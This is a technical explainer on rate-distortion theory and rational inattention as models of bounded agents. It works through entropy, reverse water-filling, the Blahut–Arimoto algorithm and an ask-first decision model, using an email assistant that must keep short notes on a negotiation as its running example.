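# Rate-distortion and rational inattention as models of bounded AI agents

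## What does it mean to give an agent a limited information capacity?

Rate-distortion theory, rational inattention, the information bottleneck and information-theoretic bounded rationality are mathematical theories of agents that cannot take in, keep or use all the information that reaches them. An agent here is anything that receives information and acts on it, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The theories come from communications engineering, economics and machine learning, but each combines a limit or penalty on information with a measure of how well the agent does. From these one can derive which information the best possible agent would keep or lose.

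Suppose an assistant built on a language model handles a manager's email. A negotiation with a client has run to four hundred messages, and the assistant can keep only a few lines of notes from one day to the next. The messages include the day of the next meeting, the client's dislike of long replies, a discount the manager offered and then withdrew, and an early request from the company's lawyer to approve anything that mentions price. The assistant has to leave most of this out of its notes. If it leaves out the lawyer's request, it will from then on treat a draft the lawyer has approved the same as one still awaiting approval. It will have dropped a distinction, which is a difference between two situations that an agent's internal state or behaviour reflects.

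Oversight means people checking, correcting and stopping an AI system, and the tools they use to do so. It depends on the system behaving differently in cases that people want to distinguish, such as a permitted action and a forbidden one. An assistant might lose the lawyer's request because its notes were too short to hold it, or because nobody had set a high penalty for forgetting it. Longer notes would fix only the first problem.

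### Bits, channels and capacity

The units come from Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), who measured information by the uncertainty it removes and deliberately set aside what messages mean. The uncertainty of a variable X is its entropy:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of the value x, and the sum runs over all possible values. The result is in bits if the logarithm is base 2, or in nats if it is the natural logarithm. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

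If the next meeting is equally likely to fall on Tuesday or Thursday, the day has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose also that one conversation in a hundred needs a lawyer's approval. Learning that a conversation needs approval provides log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, while learning that it doesn't provides about 0.014 bits. Weighted by how often each happens, the average is about 0.08 bits. The approval question therefore adds less than a tenth as much to the assistant's uncertainty as the meeting day does, because entropy depends only on how probable the outcomes are, regardless of the consequences of getting them wrong.

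Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, a set of lecture notes, writes it as

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. It is never negative, and it comes out the same whichever variable one starts from. The two variables need not be of the same kind either, so one can ask how many bits a page of notes carries about a conversation, or an action about the situation that prompted it.

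This quantity is different from accuracy. Shannon imagined a line that sends 1,000 random binary digits a second, with noise flipping one digit in a hundred. The line transmits 919 bits a second, not 990, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong, and this uncertainty reduces the information received by 0.081 bits per digit. If the noise is so heavy that the received digits bear no relation to the sent ones, half of them still match by chance, but the line transmits no information. Similarly, a note template that always reads "no approval needed" is right in 99% of conversations but has zero mutual information with the truth.

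A channel is anything that turns an input into an output, and the probability of each output given each input describes it completely. Shannon had wires and radio bands in mind, but the definition also fits the step from conversation to notes. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) surveys work that treats an agent's whole policy (its rule for choosing actions) as a channel from situations to actions. The rate is the mutual information between what the agent is exposed to and what it retains or does, and the capacity is the upper limit on the rate. An agent that acts identically in every situation has a rate of zero.

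*The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) notes that a memory T with |T| possible states can carry at most log₂ |T| bits about anything. Three yes/no boxes have eight possible states, so they hold at most 3 bits about the four hundred messages, however they are filled in. A note of a hundred characters, drawn from 26 letters and a space, could hold 475 bits, but a note in ordinary English holds nearer 240, because English is about half redundant by Shannon's estimate.

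### What an error costs

Capacity limits how much information an agent can keep but doesn't determine which information it keeps. To determine that, the theory needs a distortion measure, a function that scores how bad it is to represent one situation as another. Shannon pointed out that such a function resembles a distance between the original message and the recovered one, but need not be symmetric. For the assistant, recording "approved" when the draft is awaiting approval may be far worse than the reverse mistake. For strings of symbols, the usual measure is the fraction of symbols that are wrong, which counts every error equally. Other measures give some errors little weight. The ear is fairly insensitive to the phase of a sound wave, for example, so a measure suited to speech can almost ignore phase errors.

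Suppose the assistant has room for a single yes/no box and must use it for either the meeting day or the approval question. Without a note on the day, it guesses and is wrong half the time. Without a note on approval, it assumes that none is necessary and is wrong 1% of the time. If a wrong day counts as a loss of 1 unit and a missed approval as a loss of c units, using the box for the day leaves an expected loss of 0.01 × c, and using it for approval leaves an expected loss of 0.5. Using the box for approval is therefore better only if c exceeds 50. Below that figure, an assistant that does its job perfectly, by the measure it was built on, doesn't record whether the lawyer's approval is needed. What the assistant records thus depends on the loss assigned to each error, even when its capacity stays the same.

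### Why later steps cannot repair the loss

Suppose the assistant writes its notes from the conversation and then its reply from the notes alone. Call these X, Y and Z. The data-processing inequality holds that

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Later processing cannot restore information that an earlier step lost. In Tulsiani's proof, Z adds nothing about X once Y is known, so the pair (Y, Z) carries exactly as much information about X as Y does. Discarding Y cannot increase that amount. A more capable model may use the same notes better, but they contain no more information for it to use. Fano's inequality, also in Tulsiani's lecture notes, gives a minimum error rate based on the missing information. If the model's notes carry half a bit about an evenly balanced yes/no fact, any method of guessing from them will be wrong at least about 11% of the time.

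The inequality applies only when the notes are the only route from the conversation to the reply. An assistant that can search the old mailbox or ask the manager has a second route. Shannon analysed a similar case, in which an observer sees both the original message and the received one and sends corrections over an extra line. To remove nearly all the errors, the extra line needs a capacity at least equal to the uncertainty about the original message that remains after the first transmission, which is 81 bits a second for the noisy line above. The assistant can therefore recover missing information, but only by getting it again from an outside source, which also uses capacity.

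Compression doesn't always lose relevant information. The number of heads in a run of tosses is as useful as the full record for judging which of two differently weighted coins produced it, because the order of the tosses carries no information about the coin. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. Sufficiency is relative to a question, so notes that are sufficient for closing a deal may not show who had to approve it.

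### One objective in four theories

Shannon's 1948 paper ended with lossy transmission, where the receiver tolerates some distortion, and a 1959 paper developed the subject into rate-distortion theory. In the 1950s, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that real decision-makers, short of time and knowledge, settle for an option that is good enough, a practice called satisficing. *Rational Inattention*, a 2021 review by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, opens with his 1971 remark that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Later theories used Shannon's units to model the limited decision-makers Simon described, but they differ somewhat from his approach. As Arumugam and colleagues observe, researchers have usually contrasted satisficing with the search for an optimum, whereas most of these models optimize within a limit.

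All four theories can take the same form. The agent behaves so as to maximise

expected value − λ × information processed

where λ is the information price, the utility the agent gives up per unit of information. A high price acts like a low capacity.

In rate-distortion theory, the value is the negative of the distortion, and whoever sets up the problem has to supply the distortion measure. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, objected that the right measure is rarely available and that an arbitrary measure makes the choice of what to keep arbitrary too. In their method, the value is the information that the compressed version retains about a second variable, the relevance variable. A compressed speech recording therefore keeps different features depending on whether that variable is the transcript or the speaker's identity. In rational inattention,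 which began with Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, the value is the utility of an economic decision-maker who chooses what to learn as well as what to do. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, measure the information penalty from a different starting point. They penalize the agent for moving away from a default policy, which is what it does before it processes any information about the case at hand.

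Suppose the assistant's default policy, when it knows nothing about a particular draft, is to send it with probability 99% and hold it back with probability 1%. Ortega and Braun measure the information required to move from the default Q to a new policy P by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]. Becoming certain to send takes about 0.014 bits, and becoming certain to hold the draft back takes 6.6. These figures are the same as for the two pieces of news about approval, and for the same reason, but they now describe a change in what the agent does. A lemma in Tishby and colleagues' paper implies that the divergence, averaged over all situations, is smallest only when the default equals the agent's own average behaviour, and that it then equals the mutual information between situation and action.

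A cap on information and a penalty per bit lead to the same family of solutions, and for many purposes they are interchangeable. Sims used a hard cap, as Maćkowiak and colleagues note, while much of the later work uses a penalty. The agent's behavior differs between the two when the stakes change. If every gain and loss becomes ten times larger, an agent with a fixed penalty per bit will take in more information, because each bit is now worth more to it. An agent that already fills a fixed cap will behave as before, and will change what information it keeps only if the relative severity of different errors changes.

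### The limits of a language-model agent

An agent built on a language model has several limits. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that ordinarily stay fixed in use, are finite in number and precision, so they can retain only a limited amount of the training data. Its context window limits how much text the model can consider at once. When the agent's history outgrows the window, the surrounding software may replace the earlier part with a shorter version, which is called compaction. The email assistant with its notes is in this position. The model also performs a bounded amount of computation for each fragment of text it produces, although it can do more in total by writing out intermediate steps.

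The first two are limits on information in Shannon's sense. The third is not, and the theories have no separate term for it. A large number fully determines its prime factors, so it carries all the information about them, but finding them may take more arithmetic than an agent can do. Similarly, the mailbox assistant may have the lawyer's request in its context window word for word, along with a later message that narrows it and another that grants an exception, and still fail to work out whether today's draft needs approval. The context window then contains enough information to distinguish drafts that need approval from those that don't, but the assistant's actions don't reflect the distinction. An analyst who fits an information price to those actions will record a high price, even though the assistant failed because the inference was difficult.

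Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, partly close this gap by modelling deliberation as a random search. If a fraction p of the options is acceptable, the agent needs 1/p attempts on average, and the model gives the decision a penalty proportional to the logarithm of that number. Each extra bit then doubles the expected length of the search, so ten bits correspond to about a thousand attempts. They also list rival theories that measure computation directly, including bounded optimality, which restricts the complexity of the program that the agent runs. Their own account assumes that a single parameter, the inverse of λ, can represent every constraint on deliberation. This is a strong assumption, because an agent's constraints can change separately. A larger context window, for example, leaves the weights unchanged. The conversion from bits to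 effort also assumes that the agent can do no better than sample options and check them, which is hardly true of working out what three emails jointly require.

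## Which details does the best lossy code drop first?

Rate-distortion theory gives the fewest bits needed to keep the average error within a chosen limit, given how often each situation occurs and how bad each error is. A code is a rule for turning an original into a shorter description and the description back into an approximate copy. If the best code drops a detail, no code that keeps the detail and uses the same number of bits can have a lower average error, at least by the designer's measure of error.

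### The rate-distortion function

The central quantity is

R(D) = min I(X;X̂), subject to E[d(X,X̂)] ≤ D

Here X is the original, X̂ is the copy, d is the distortion measure and E is the average over all situations. The minimum runs over every channel from originals to copies, so R(D) is the least mutual information that keeps the average distortion at or below D. Cover and Thomas (1991) prove in the textbook chapter *Rate Distortion Theory* that if a source produces independent items, no code can keep the average distortion at or below D with fewer than R(D) bits per item. Codes that describe long blocks of items together can come as close to R(D) as one likes.

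The curve never rises as D grows, because every code that meets a tight limit also meets a looser one. It is also convex, meaning it lies below the straight line between any two of its points. This is because using one code for half the items and another for the rest gives the average of their rates and distortions, and the best code at that average distortion needs no more bits than this mixture. The first bits added to an empty description therefore remove the most error, and later bits remove less. The curve reaches zero at the distortion of the best constant answer, because an agent that tolerates that much error can respond identically to everything.

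For a Gaussian (bell-shaped) variable with variance σ² and squared error as the distortion, the formula is

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) for D ≤ σ², and 0 for larger D

With no bits, the best guess is the mean, so the average squared error equals the variance. For a Gaussian source, each bit divides the error by four. No other distribution with the same variance needs more bits to reach the same error.

### Several details competing for the same bits

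Suppose the email assistant scores each conversation for legal risk, the client's patience and the formality the client prefers. The scores are independent and Gaussian, with variances 8, 2 and 0.5, and for now an error of a given size counts equally on each scale. The assistant must divide its bits among the three scores to minimise the total squared error.

Cover and Thomas solve this with a Lagrange multiplier, a number μ that converts distortion into rate. Writing Dᵢ for the error left in component i, the code has to minimise

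Σ ½ ln(σᵢ²/Dᵢ) + μ Σ Dᵢ

Setting the derivative with respect to each Dᵢ to zero gives 1/(2Dᵢ) = μ, so every component that gets any bits ends up with the same error. Call that error θ. A component whose variance is already below θ needs no description, since guessing its mean does better than θ. The result is

Dᵢ = min(θ, σᵢ²) and Rᵢ = max(0, ½ log₂(σᵢ²/θ))

Engineers call this reverse water-filling. They picture each variance as a column standing in water of depth θ. A column taller than θ gets bits according to the ratio of its height to θ, and a submerged column gets none.

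| Water level θ | Legal risk (variance 8) | Patience (2) | Formality (0.5) | Total bits | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.5 |

As the number of available bits shrinks, the code drops the smallest components first. It loses formality at 3 bits, patience at 1 bit and legal risk only at 0 bits. Each bit spent on a component divides its error by four, so a bit reduces total error most when it goes to the component with the largest remaining error. If the note starts empty, the first bit goes entirely to legal risk and cuts its error from 8 to 2, the same as patience. The next two bits are split equally between them and bring both errors down to 0.5, the point beyond which formality also starts to receive bits. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector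 Sources* (2024) states the extreme case: when the tolerated distortion is high enough, only the component with the largest variance gets any bits.

Real details are seldom independent. *On the Gaussian-Quadratic Rate-Distortion Function for Vector Sources with Individual Distortion Constraints* (2026) describes the standard treatment, which rotates correlated variables into independent combinations and applies water-filling to those. Suppose the assistant records how acceptable each draft is to the manager and to the lawyer. Each score has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The independent combinations are the sum of the two scores, which after scaling has variance 1.9, and their difference, which has variance 0.1. At any water level between those two variances, the code keeps only the sum, so the two scores agree for every draft in its copy, and the cases in which the lawyer objects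 to something the manager likes are lost.

### Adding weights

Now suppose errors in component i have weight wᵢ, so the code minimises Σ wᵢDᵢ. Multiplying component i by √wᵢ turns its weighted error into an ordinary squared error and its variance into wᵢσᵢ². The earlier solution then applies to the rescaled components.

Suppose whoever built the assistant cared mainly about closing deals, so errors about legal risk have a weight of only 0.05. The code drops components in order of variance times weight, lowest first, and legal risk now behaves like a component of variance 8 × 0.05 = 0.4. At water level 1 it gets no bits, where before it got 1.5. The code now drops it before formality (0.5) and patience (2), although it varies more than either of them.

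With more capacity, the code would eventually include legal risk again, but only once the water level fell below 0.4. By then, it would have spent 1.16 bits on patience and 0.16 on formality. If legal risk had a weight of 1, the code would have spent 1.16 of those same 1.32 bits on it. The designer can also set a separate limit on the error in each component, which is the other case that the 2026 paper on vector sources covers. Requiring the error in legal risk to stay at or below 2 reserves one bit for it, even if that leaves too few bits for the rest of the note.

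*An Indirect Rate-Distortion Characterization for Semantic Sources* (2022) derives a version of weighted water-filling for a code that takes an observation as input but must also convey the state behind it, provided the components can be separated.

### A warning that is rarely true

Many of the facts that matter to oversight are yes/no facts. Take a flag that is true with probability p, and let every wrong entry count as one error. Someone who knows the copy and also knows whether it is wrong can work out the original. The uncertainty left by the copy is therefore no greater than the uncertainty about whether it is wrong, which is at most H(D) when errors occur with a probability no higher than D (below one half). This gives

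R(D) = H(p) − H(D) for D ≤ min(p, 1 − p), and 0 for larger D

Suppose 1% of drafts carry a warning. Recording perfectly which drafts have one takes 0.081 bits per draft. If a 1% error rate is acceptable, the required rate is H(0.01) − H(0.01) = 0, and the best code records no warnings.

The loss begins well before that point. Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, derives how often the best code uses each answer, which is (p − D)/(1 − 2D) for "warning". At a tolerated error rate of 0.5%, the code reports a warning on about 0.5% of drafts, half as many as contain one. It misses nearly two hundred warnings for every false alarm. Although the distortion measure weights both errors equally, the code saves bits by giving the common answer more often than it is true.

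A different measure changes this. *Modelling the Utility of Group Testing for Public Health Surveillance* (Koliander and Pichler, 2021) applies rate-distortion theory to the use of scarce tests in an epidemic. In its example, 1% of people are infected, and missing an infection is fifty times as bad as a false alarm. By the paper's formula, holding the average loss to 0.01 takes about 0.061 bits per person, whereas the equal-error code needed no bits at that level. At that rate, the best code misses practically nobody who is infected, but it reports an infection in about 2% of people, half of them wrongly.

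Even under the fifty-to-one measure, a code with no capacity drops the flag. With no tests, calling everyone healthy has an expected loss of 0.5 per person and calling everyone infected has one of 0.99, so calling everyone healthy is still best. The default reverses only when a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. With that weighting, an email assistant with no capacity would hold back every draft. It would still lose the distinction between flagged and unflagged drafts entirely, but its errors would be on the cautious side.

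Between these extremes, Koliander and Pichler consider testing people in groups and treating everyone in a positive group as infected. With groups of 32, this uses about 0.03 tests per person and misses no infected person. The average loss is about 0.27, roughly half the loss without tests. If treating a healthy person as infected counted as much as missing an infected one, the same procedure would be far worse than testing nobody, which would have a loss of 0.01.

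A designer can instead forbid an error outright by giving it infinite distortion. *Rate-distortion Theory with Non-finite Distortion Measures* (2014), a Princeton blog post, shows that the effect depends on whether the code has a safe answer, one that is always permitted. If both kinds of error are forbidden, a yes/no flag takes a full bit however rare it is, because even the least likely sequence needs its own description. If there is a safe answer, the code can use it for a whole block whenever it finds no acceptable description. This requires one extra message, which adds nothing to the rate over long blocks. "Ask the lawyer" is a safe answer if a needless question is merely a nuisance, and forbidding missed warnings then takes hardly more capacity than penalising them heavily.

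### Computing the best code

For most combinations of probabilities and distortions, no simple formula gives the best code. The standard way to compute it is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Blahut and Arimoto published independently in 1972. It needs a number s, the most information the code should use to avoid one unit of distortion. This number is 1/λ, where λ is the weight on information relative to distortion. The algorithm runs as follows.

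1. List the possible copies and give each the same starting probability r(x̂).
2. For each original x, assign each copy a probability proportional to r(x̂) e^(−s d(x,x̂)). Copies that are already common gain, and copies far from the original lose.
3. Recalculate r(x̂) as the overall frequency with which each copy now occurs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, then calculate the rate and the distortion.

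Each pass either lowers the sum of the rate and s times the distortion or leaves it unchanged. Each value of s gives one point on the curve, and varying s traces the whole curve. In Krishnamachari's binary examples, the numbers settle to within one part in ten billion in at most 50 passes.

The 1% flag shows how a distinction disappears. If s makes avoiding an error worth 3.3 bits, the exponential factor for a wrong copy is 0.1. The probability of the answer "warning" starts at 50%, falls to 9.9% after one pass, then to 1.6% and 0.3%, and continues towards zero. The rarer the answer becomes, the more information each use of it takes, so the next pass uses it even less. The answer stays in use only if avoiding an error is worth more than log₂ 99, or about 6.6 bits. If a missed warning counts fifty times as much and nothing else changes, the probability settles at 1.1%. The code then reports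 practically every real warning, with one false alarm for every nine real warnings.

The threshold of 6.6 bits also shows that the rule of variance times weight is specific to Gaussian components. The flag has a variance of about 0.01. The code would drop a Gaussian detail with that variance unless avoiding a unit of squared error were worth about 73 bits. A yes/no fact takes far fewer bits to describe, so the code keeps it longer than its variance would suggest. For independent details of any kind, the order in which the code drops them depends on how much weighted error the first small fraction of a bit removes from each.

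Later work has made the algorithm more convenient. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Constrained BA Algorithm for Rate-Distortion and Distortion-Rate Functions*, adjust s during the run so that the algorithm reaches a chosen distortion directly. *Successive Refinement of Abstract Sources* (2017) gives a stopping rule that guarantees a given accuracy. A more basic restriction remains. As Tishby and colleagues point out, the algorithm finds the best way to assign originals to a given list of copies, but it doesn't choose the list. For example, if the assistant's note template has no entry for "awaiting approval", changing s won't add one.

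### Long blocks, averages and ideal codes

R(D) is a limit that codes approach as blocks grow longer. Cover and Thomas give the example of describing a single Gaussian number with one bit. The best code records whether the number is above or below the mean, which leaves an error of 0.36 times the variance. Over long blocks, one bit per number can reduce the error to 0.25 times the variance. Krishnamachari works out the best code with four descriptions for three tosses of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. The four descriptions are three tails and the three sequences with one head, and the code records every other sequence as one with one head. It uses 0.667 bits per toss, while a long-block code with the same error rate would need 0.475.

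Short blocks are especially inefficient for rare flags. A batch of 400 drafts contains four warnings on average, but about one batch in ten contains seven or more, and those batches need longer descriptions. Krishnamachari presents an approximation that adds an amount proportional to 1/√n to the bits per item for a block of n items. *Third-Order Asymptotics for Fixed-Length Lossy Compression of Discrete Memoryless Sources* (2026) credits the result to two pairs of researchers who reached it independently. If the assistant must keep errors to 0.5% in nine batches out of ten, the approximation gives about 0.078 bits per draft instead of 0.035.

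The theory also scores a block by its average distortion. Cover and Thomas note that one might prefer to use the worst single error, but that their results don't apply directly to that case. A code can therefore meet the limit on average distortion while losing the approval that mattered most, unless the distortion measure weights that approval separately.

The theorem proves that good codes exist but doesn't provide a practical one. Its proof draws a list of descriptions at random and searches it for a good match. For 400 items at half a bit each, the list would have 2²⁰⁰ entries, too many to search. Practical systems use other methods and may fall well short of the limit, so they can lose details that the best code would keep at the same rate and with the same weights. If a real agent forgets that a draft needs approval, the cause may be too few bits, too low a weight on that detail, or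 a poor code.

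## What does a rationally inattentive decision-maker ignore?

Rational inattention derives its distortion measure from the decision, so mistaking one situation for another is bad only to the extent that it leads the agent to a worse action. Engh recounts in *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets* (2026) that the theory was developed to explain why economic variables respond slowly to events. Sims let an agent's actions depend on its observations only through a channel of finite capacity, and found that this limit can play much the same role in a model as an adjustment cost.

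### Choosing what to learn

Much of the later work uses a static version, in which the agent decides once. The state x might be whether a draft needs approval, and the agent's prior belief gives each state a probability g(x). Each option i has utility U(i,x) in state x. The agent first chooses an information strategy, which sets the probability of receiving each possible signal in each state. After receiving a signal, it updates its belief by Bayes' rule and takes the option with the highest expected utility. The best strategy maximises expected utility minus λ times the mutual information between signal and state.

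*Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) lets the information price λ vary with the situation instead of treating it as a fixed trait of the agent, because clearly organised information takes less effort to learn from.

Many older models of information acquisition offered the agent one piece of information for a fixed fee. A rationally inattentive agent can instead choose any signal, so it can ask any question and accept an answer of any reliability. This assumption fits badly in a case Maćkowiak and colleagues mention, where a prospector has to drill a test well to learn whether there is oil underground because no cheaper or vaguer signal exists.

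### One signal for each action

Suppose two different signals both lead the email assistant to hold a draft back. If the signals are merged, the assistant learns only that one of the two occurred. Holding was best after either signal, so it is still best, and expected utility stays the same. But the merged signal carries less information and so incurs a smaller information penalty, which means the original strategy was not optimal. Matějka and McKay use this argument in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* to prove that, under the best strategy, each action is chosen at only one belief. Signals and actions therefore match one to one, and the information penalty is λ times the mutual information between state and action.

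An assistant that can only send or hold thus ends up with one of at most two beliefs about any draft. It has the same belief about the reason for every draft it holds. If the lawyer later asks whether the problem was a discount or a confidentiality clause, the assistant can't say anything specific to that draft. It would distinguish the two reasons only if they called for different actions, such as sending the draft to different people.

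### The choice rule

Let P(i|x) be the probability that the agent takes option i in state x, and P(i) the average of this over all states. The agent maximises

Σ g(x) Σ P(i|x) [U(i,x) − λ ln(P(i|x)/P(i))]

where the outer sum runs over states and the inner one over options. Raising P(i|x) a little also raises P(i), but Engh notes that this has no first-order effect on the mutual information. So in any given state, the expression in square brackets must have the same value for every option the agent uses. If it didn't, the agent could gain by shifting some probability from one option to another. Solving for P(i|x), and making the probabilities add up to one, gives Matějka and McKay's result:

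P(i|x) = P(i) e^(U(i,x)/λ) / Σⱼ P(j) e^(U(j,x)/λ)

The formula has the same form as the second step of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, with lost utility as the distortion. The agent nearly always takes the best option when λ is close to zero, but when λ is very high, it ignores the state and takes whichever option looked best in advance.

The state enters the formula only through the utilities. If every option has the same utility in two states, the agent treats those states alike, and lowering λ doesn't change this. An assistant that gets the same reward for sending an unapproved draft as an approved one is therefore equally likely to send either, even if checking for approval takes almost no effort.

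Matějka and McKay also write the rule with a bias term, α(i) = λ ln P(i). Since P(i) = e^(α(i)/λ), the agent chooses as if it knew the state and added α(i) to the utility of each option. The bias is never positive, and it is most negative for options the agent rarely takes. It is the same in every state, so good news about an unusual option has to outweigh it. The agent chooses P(i) together with the rest of its strategy, so the bias adapts to the problem, unlike a fixed default policy.

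Maćkowiak and colleagues illustrate the bias with an employer who decides whether to hire an applicant. The applicant is either half a unit better or half a unit worse than the employer's alternative. If applicants from some group are better than the alternative by 0.2 on average, the bias towards hiring is worth about 0.1, and if they are better by 0.35, it is worth about 0.5. When the average advantage exceeds roughly 0.4, the employer hires everyone in the group without assessing them, including those who are worse than the alternative.

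### Options that drop out

The employer has stopped considering rejection. Such an option has P(i) = 0, and the choice rule then gives it zero probability in every state. To find out when this happens, one needs a condition that Engh credits to Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019). A set of average probabilities is optimal if and only if every option satisfies

Σ g(x) e^(U(i,x)/λ) / Σⱼ P(j) e^(U(j,x)/λ) ≤ 1

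with equality for the options the agent uses. The fraction compares option i with the agent's present mixture of options in one state, and the outer sum averages this comparison over the states. If the average exceeds 1, the agent gains by giving the option a little more probability. The options that keep a positive probability form the consideration set.

A rationally inattentive decision-maker may never choose an option that is often the best. In an example from Matějka and McKay, a traveller chooses between a train, which is worth 0.5 for certain, and a red and a blue bus. Each bus is equally likely to be fast, worth 1, or slow, worth 0. When the buses' speeds are negatively correlated, at least one bus is probably fast, and the traveller does better to find out which. With λ = 0.4, the condition above excludes the train once the correlation falls below about −0.31. At that point, the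 traveller never takes the train, even though it is the best choice on the 17% of days when both buses are slow.

If the two buses always run at the same speed, they are duplicates, and the traveller treats them as a single option. The train keeps its probability of one half and the buses share the other half. In multinomial logit, the standard model of random choice, adding the second bus would lower the train's probability, even though it duplicates the first. Likewise, having two equivalent buttons for consulting the lawyer would not make a rationally inattentive assistant consult the lawyer more often.

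Adding an option that is not a duplicate can bring an ignored one back. Matějka and McKay prove this with an option that pays 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, next to a safe one that always pays 0.5. If state 1 has a probability of 70% and λ is 1, the agent always chooses the safe option and learns nothing. Adding a gamble that pays 5 in state 1 and loses 5 in state 2 makes the state worth learning about, and once the agent has information about it, the ignored option is the better response to state 2. By the choice rule, the probability of choosing that option rises from zero to 30%, while the safe option is never chosen. An agent may therefore ignore an action less because of the action itself than because little else depends on the same fact.

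Something similar happens when the options form a continuous range. Matějka and Sims (2011), in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Tracking Problems*, prove that for a broad class of problems the best behaviour uses discrete actions, even though nothing in the problem is discrete. Jung, Kim and colleagues, in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems*, reach the same conclusion for agents with limited Shannon capacity, and add that such agents tend to repeat their actions. A shop that could set any price may alternate between a regular price and a sale price, because small adjustments would take up capacity that the shop can better use to avoid large mistakes.

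### Steady and volatile variables

When the agent has to match a quantity rather than pick from a list, it attends most to what varies most. Suppose it loses r times the squared difference between its action and a Gaussian target with variance σ². Maćkowiak and colleagues show that it responds to a change in the target with only a fraction of the full adjustment:

ξ = max(0, 1 − λ/(2rσ²))

This is reverse water-filling again, with λ/(2r) as the water level. If the water level is 1 and the legal risk, client patience and formality scores have variances of 8, 2 and 0.5, as before, the assistant makes 87.5% of the right adjustment to legal risk and 50% to patience, and ignores formality.

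*Optimal Sticky Prices under Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, 2005) offers an explanation for why the US price level responds slowly to monetary policy even though individual prices change often and by large amounts. The average individual price change is over 13%, yet only about a quarter of the price level's long-run response to a change in monetary policy comes within the first year. In the model, a firm's own costs and customers vary far more than the economy as a whole, so the firm follows them closely and gives less attention to aggregate conditions. When few firms respond to aggregate conditions, the overall price level moves less, which gives each firm even less reason to track it.

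Their firms have a fixed capacity for processing information, so a firm whose own market becomes more volatile attends less to everything else. An agent that instead incurs a constant penalty per bit would have no reason to do this if the two decisions are otherwise separate. Whether a busier inbox makes the assistant worse at noticing legal problems therefore depends on which kind of limit it has.

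A variable that never changes needs no attention, and ignoring it does no harm if the prior is right. The assistant could follow a permanent ban on mentioning prices without taking in any new information. But it may miss the approval status of a particular draft, or an exception the lawyer granted last week.

### An agent that can ask first

Suppose an agent faces a series of cases, each of which is forbidden with probability 0.01 and permitted otherwise. It can ask someone before acting, or simply proceed. Asking in a permitted case wastes time and loses 1. Proceeding in a forbidden case loses L. Every other payoff is 0, and λ is 1 per nat. (The person who answers has limited attention as well, which a fixed loss of 1 captures only crudely.)

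If the agent always proceeds, the condition for asking to stay out of the consideration set is

0.99e^(−1) + 0.01e^L ≤ 1

This holds as long as L is below about 4.15. Above that, we can find the average probability of asking by solving the same condition with equality for both options, and the choice rule then gives the rest.

| Loss L from proceeding in a forbidden case | Asks in forbidden cases | Asks in permitted cases | Information per case (bits) |
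|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 58% | 0.3% | 0.033 |
| 6 | 85% | 0.5% | 0.051 |
| 10 | 99.7% | 0.6% | 0.065 |

At L = 5, always proceeding loses 0.05 per case on average. Finding out for certain whether each case is forbidden would take 0.056 nats. Each nat counts as a loss of 1, so this is more than the 0.05 it would save. The agent therefore checks only partially, losing 0.024 per case through errors and 0.023 through gathering information, or 0.047 in all. Each action also carries a penalty equal to the negative log of how often the agent takes it. The agent asks in only 0.9% of all cases, so the penalty is 4.70 for asking and 0.01 for proceeding. In a forbidden case, proceeding also loses 5, so asking scores −4.70 and proceeding scores −5.01. Because these scores are close, the agent asks in only 58% of forbidden cases.

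With L = 10, the agent compares −4.15 with −10.02, and it hardly ever proceeds wrongly or asks needless questions. Even with an infinite L, it would ask needless questions in only about 0.6% of permitted cases, because at this information price it can tell the cases apart well enough.

L is the loss in the agent's objective, and the operator's loss may be larger. If the operator loses 10 whenever the agent proceeds in a forbidden case, but the agent's objective assigns that mistake a loss of only 4, the agent never asks and the operator loses 0.1 per case on average. With the same λ, an agent whose objective used the full loss of 10 would reduce the average to about 0.006, including the loss from needless questions.

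Reducing λ, the penalty on information, can make up for some of this gap. If λ falls to 0.5, the threshold falls to about 2.2, and an agent whose objective assigns a loss of 4 to acting in a forbidden case asks in 97% of such cases. If its objective assigns no loss, the condition for never asking is 0.99e^(−1/λ) + 0.01 ≤ 1, which holds for every positive λ, so no increase in capacity will make the agent ask.

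An agent that assigns a loss of 5 but wrongly believes that only one case in a thousand is forbidden never asks, because the loss would have to exceed 6.45 for it to ask. Maćkowiak and colleagues warn that wrong priors can do more damage under rational inattention than in other models, because they also misdirect attention.

### Do rare events go first?

It seems natural that an agent short of attention would neglect rare events before common ones. In the ask-first example, this is true only in a weak sense. For a general probability p of a forbidden case, the threshold on L is

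L = ln(0.37 + 0.63/p)

Making forbidden cases ten times rarer raises the threshold by about 2.3. If one case in a million is forbidden, the agent starts to ask once L exceeds 13.4, and at L = 20 it asks in 99.9% of forbidden cases.

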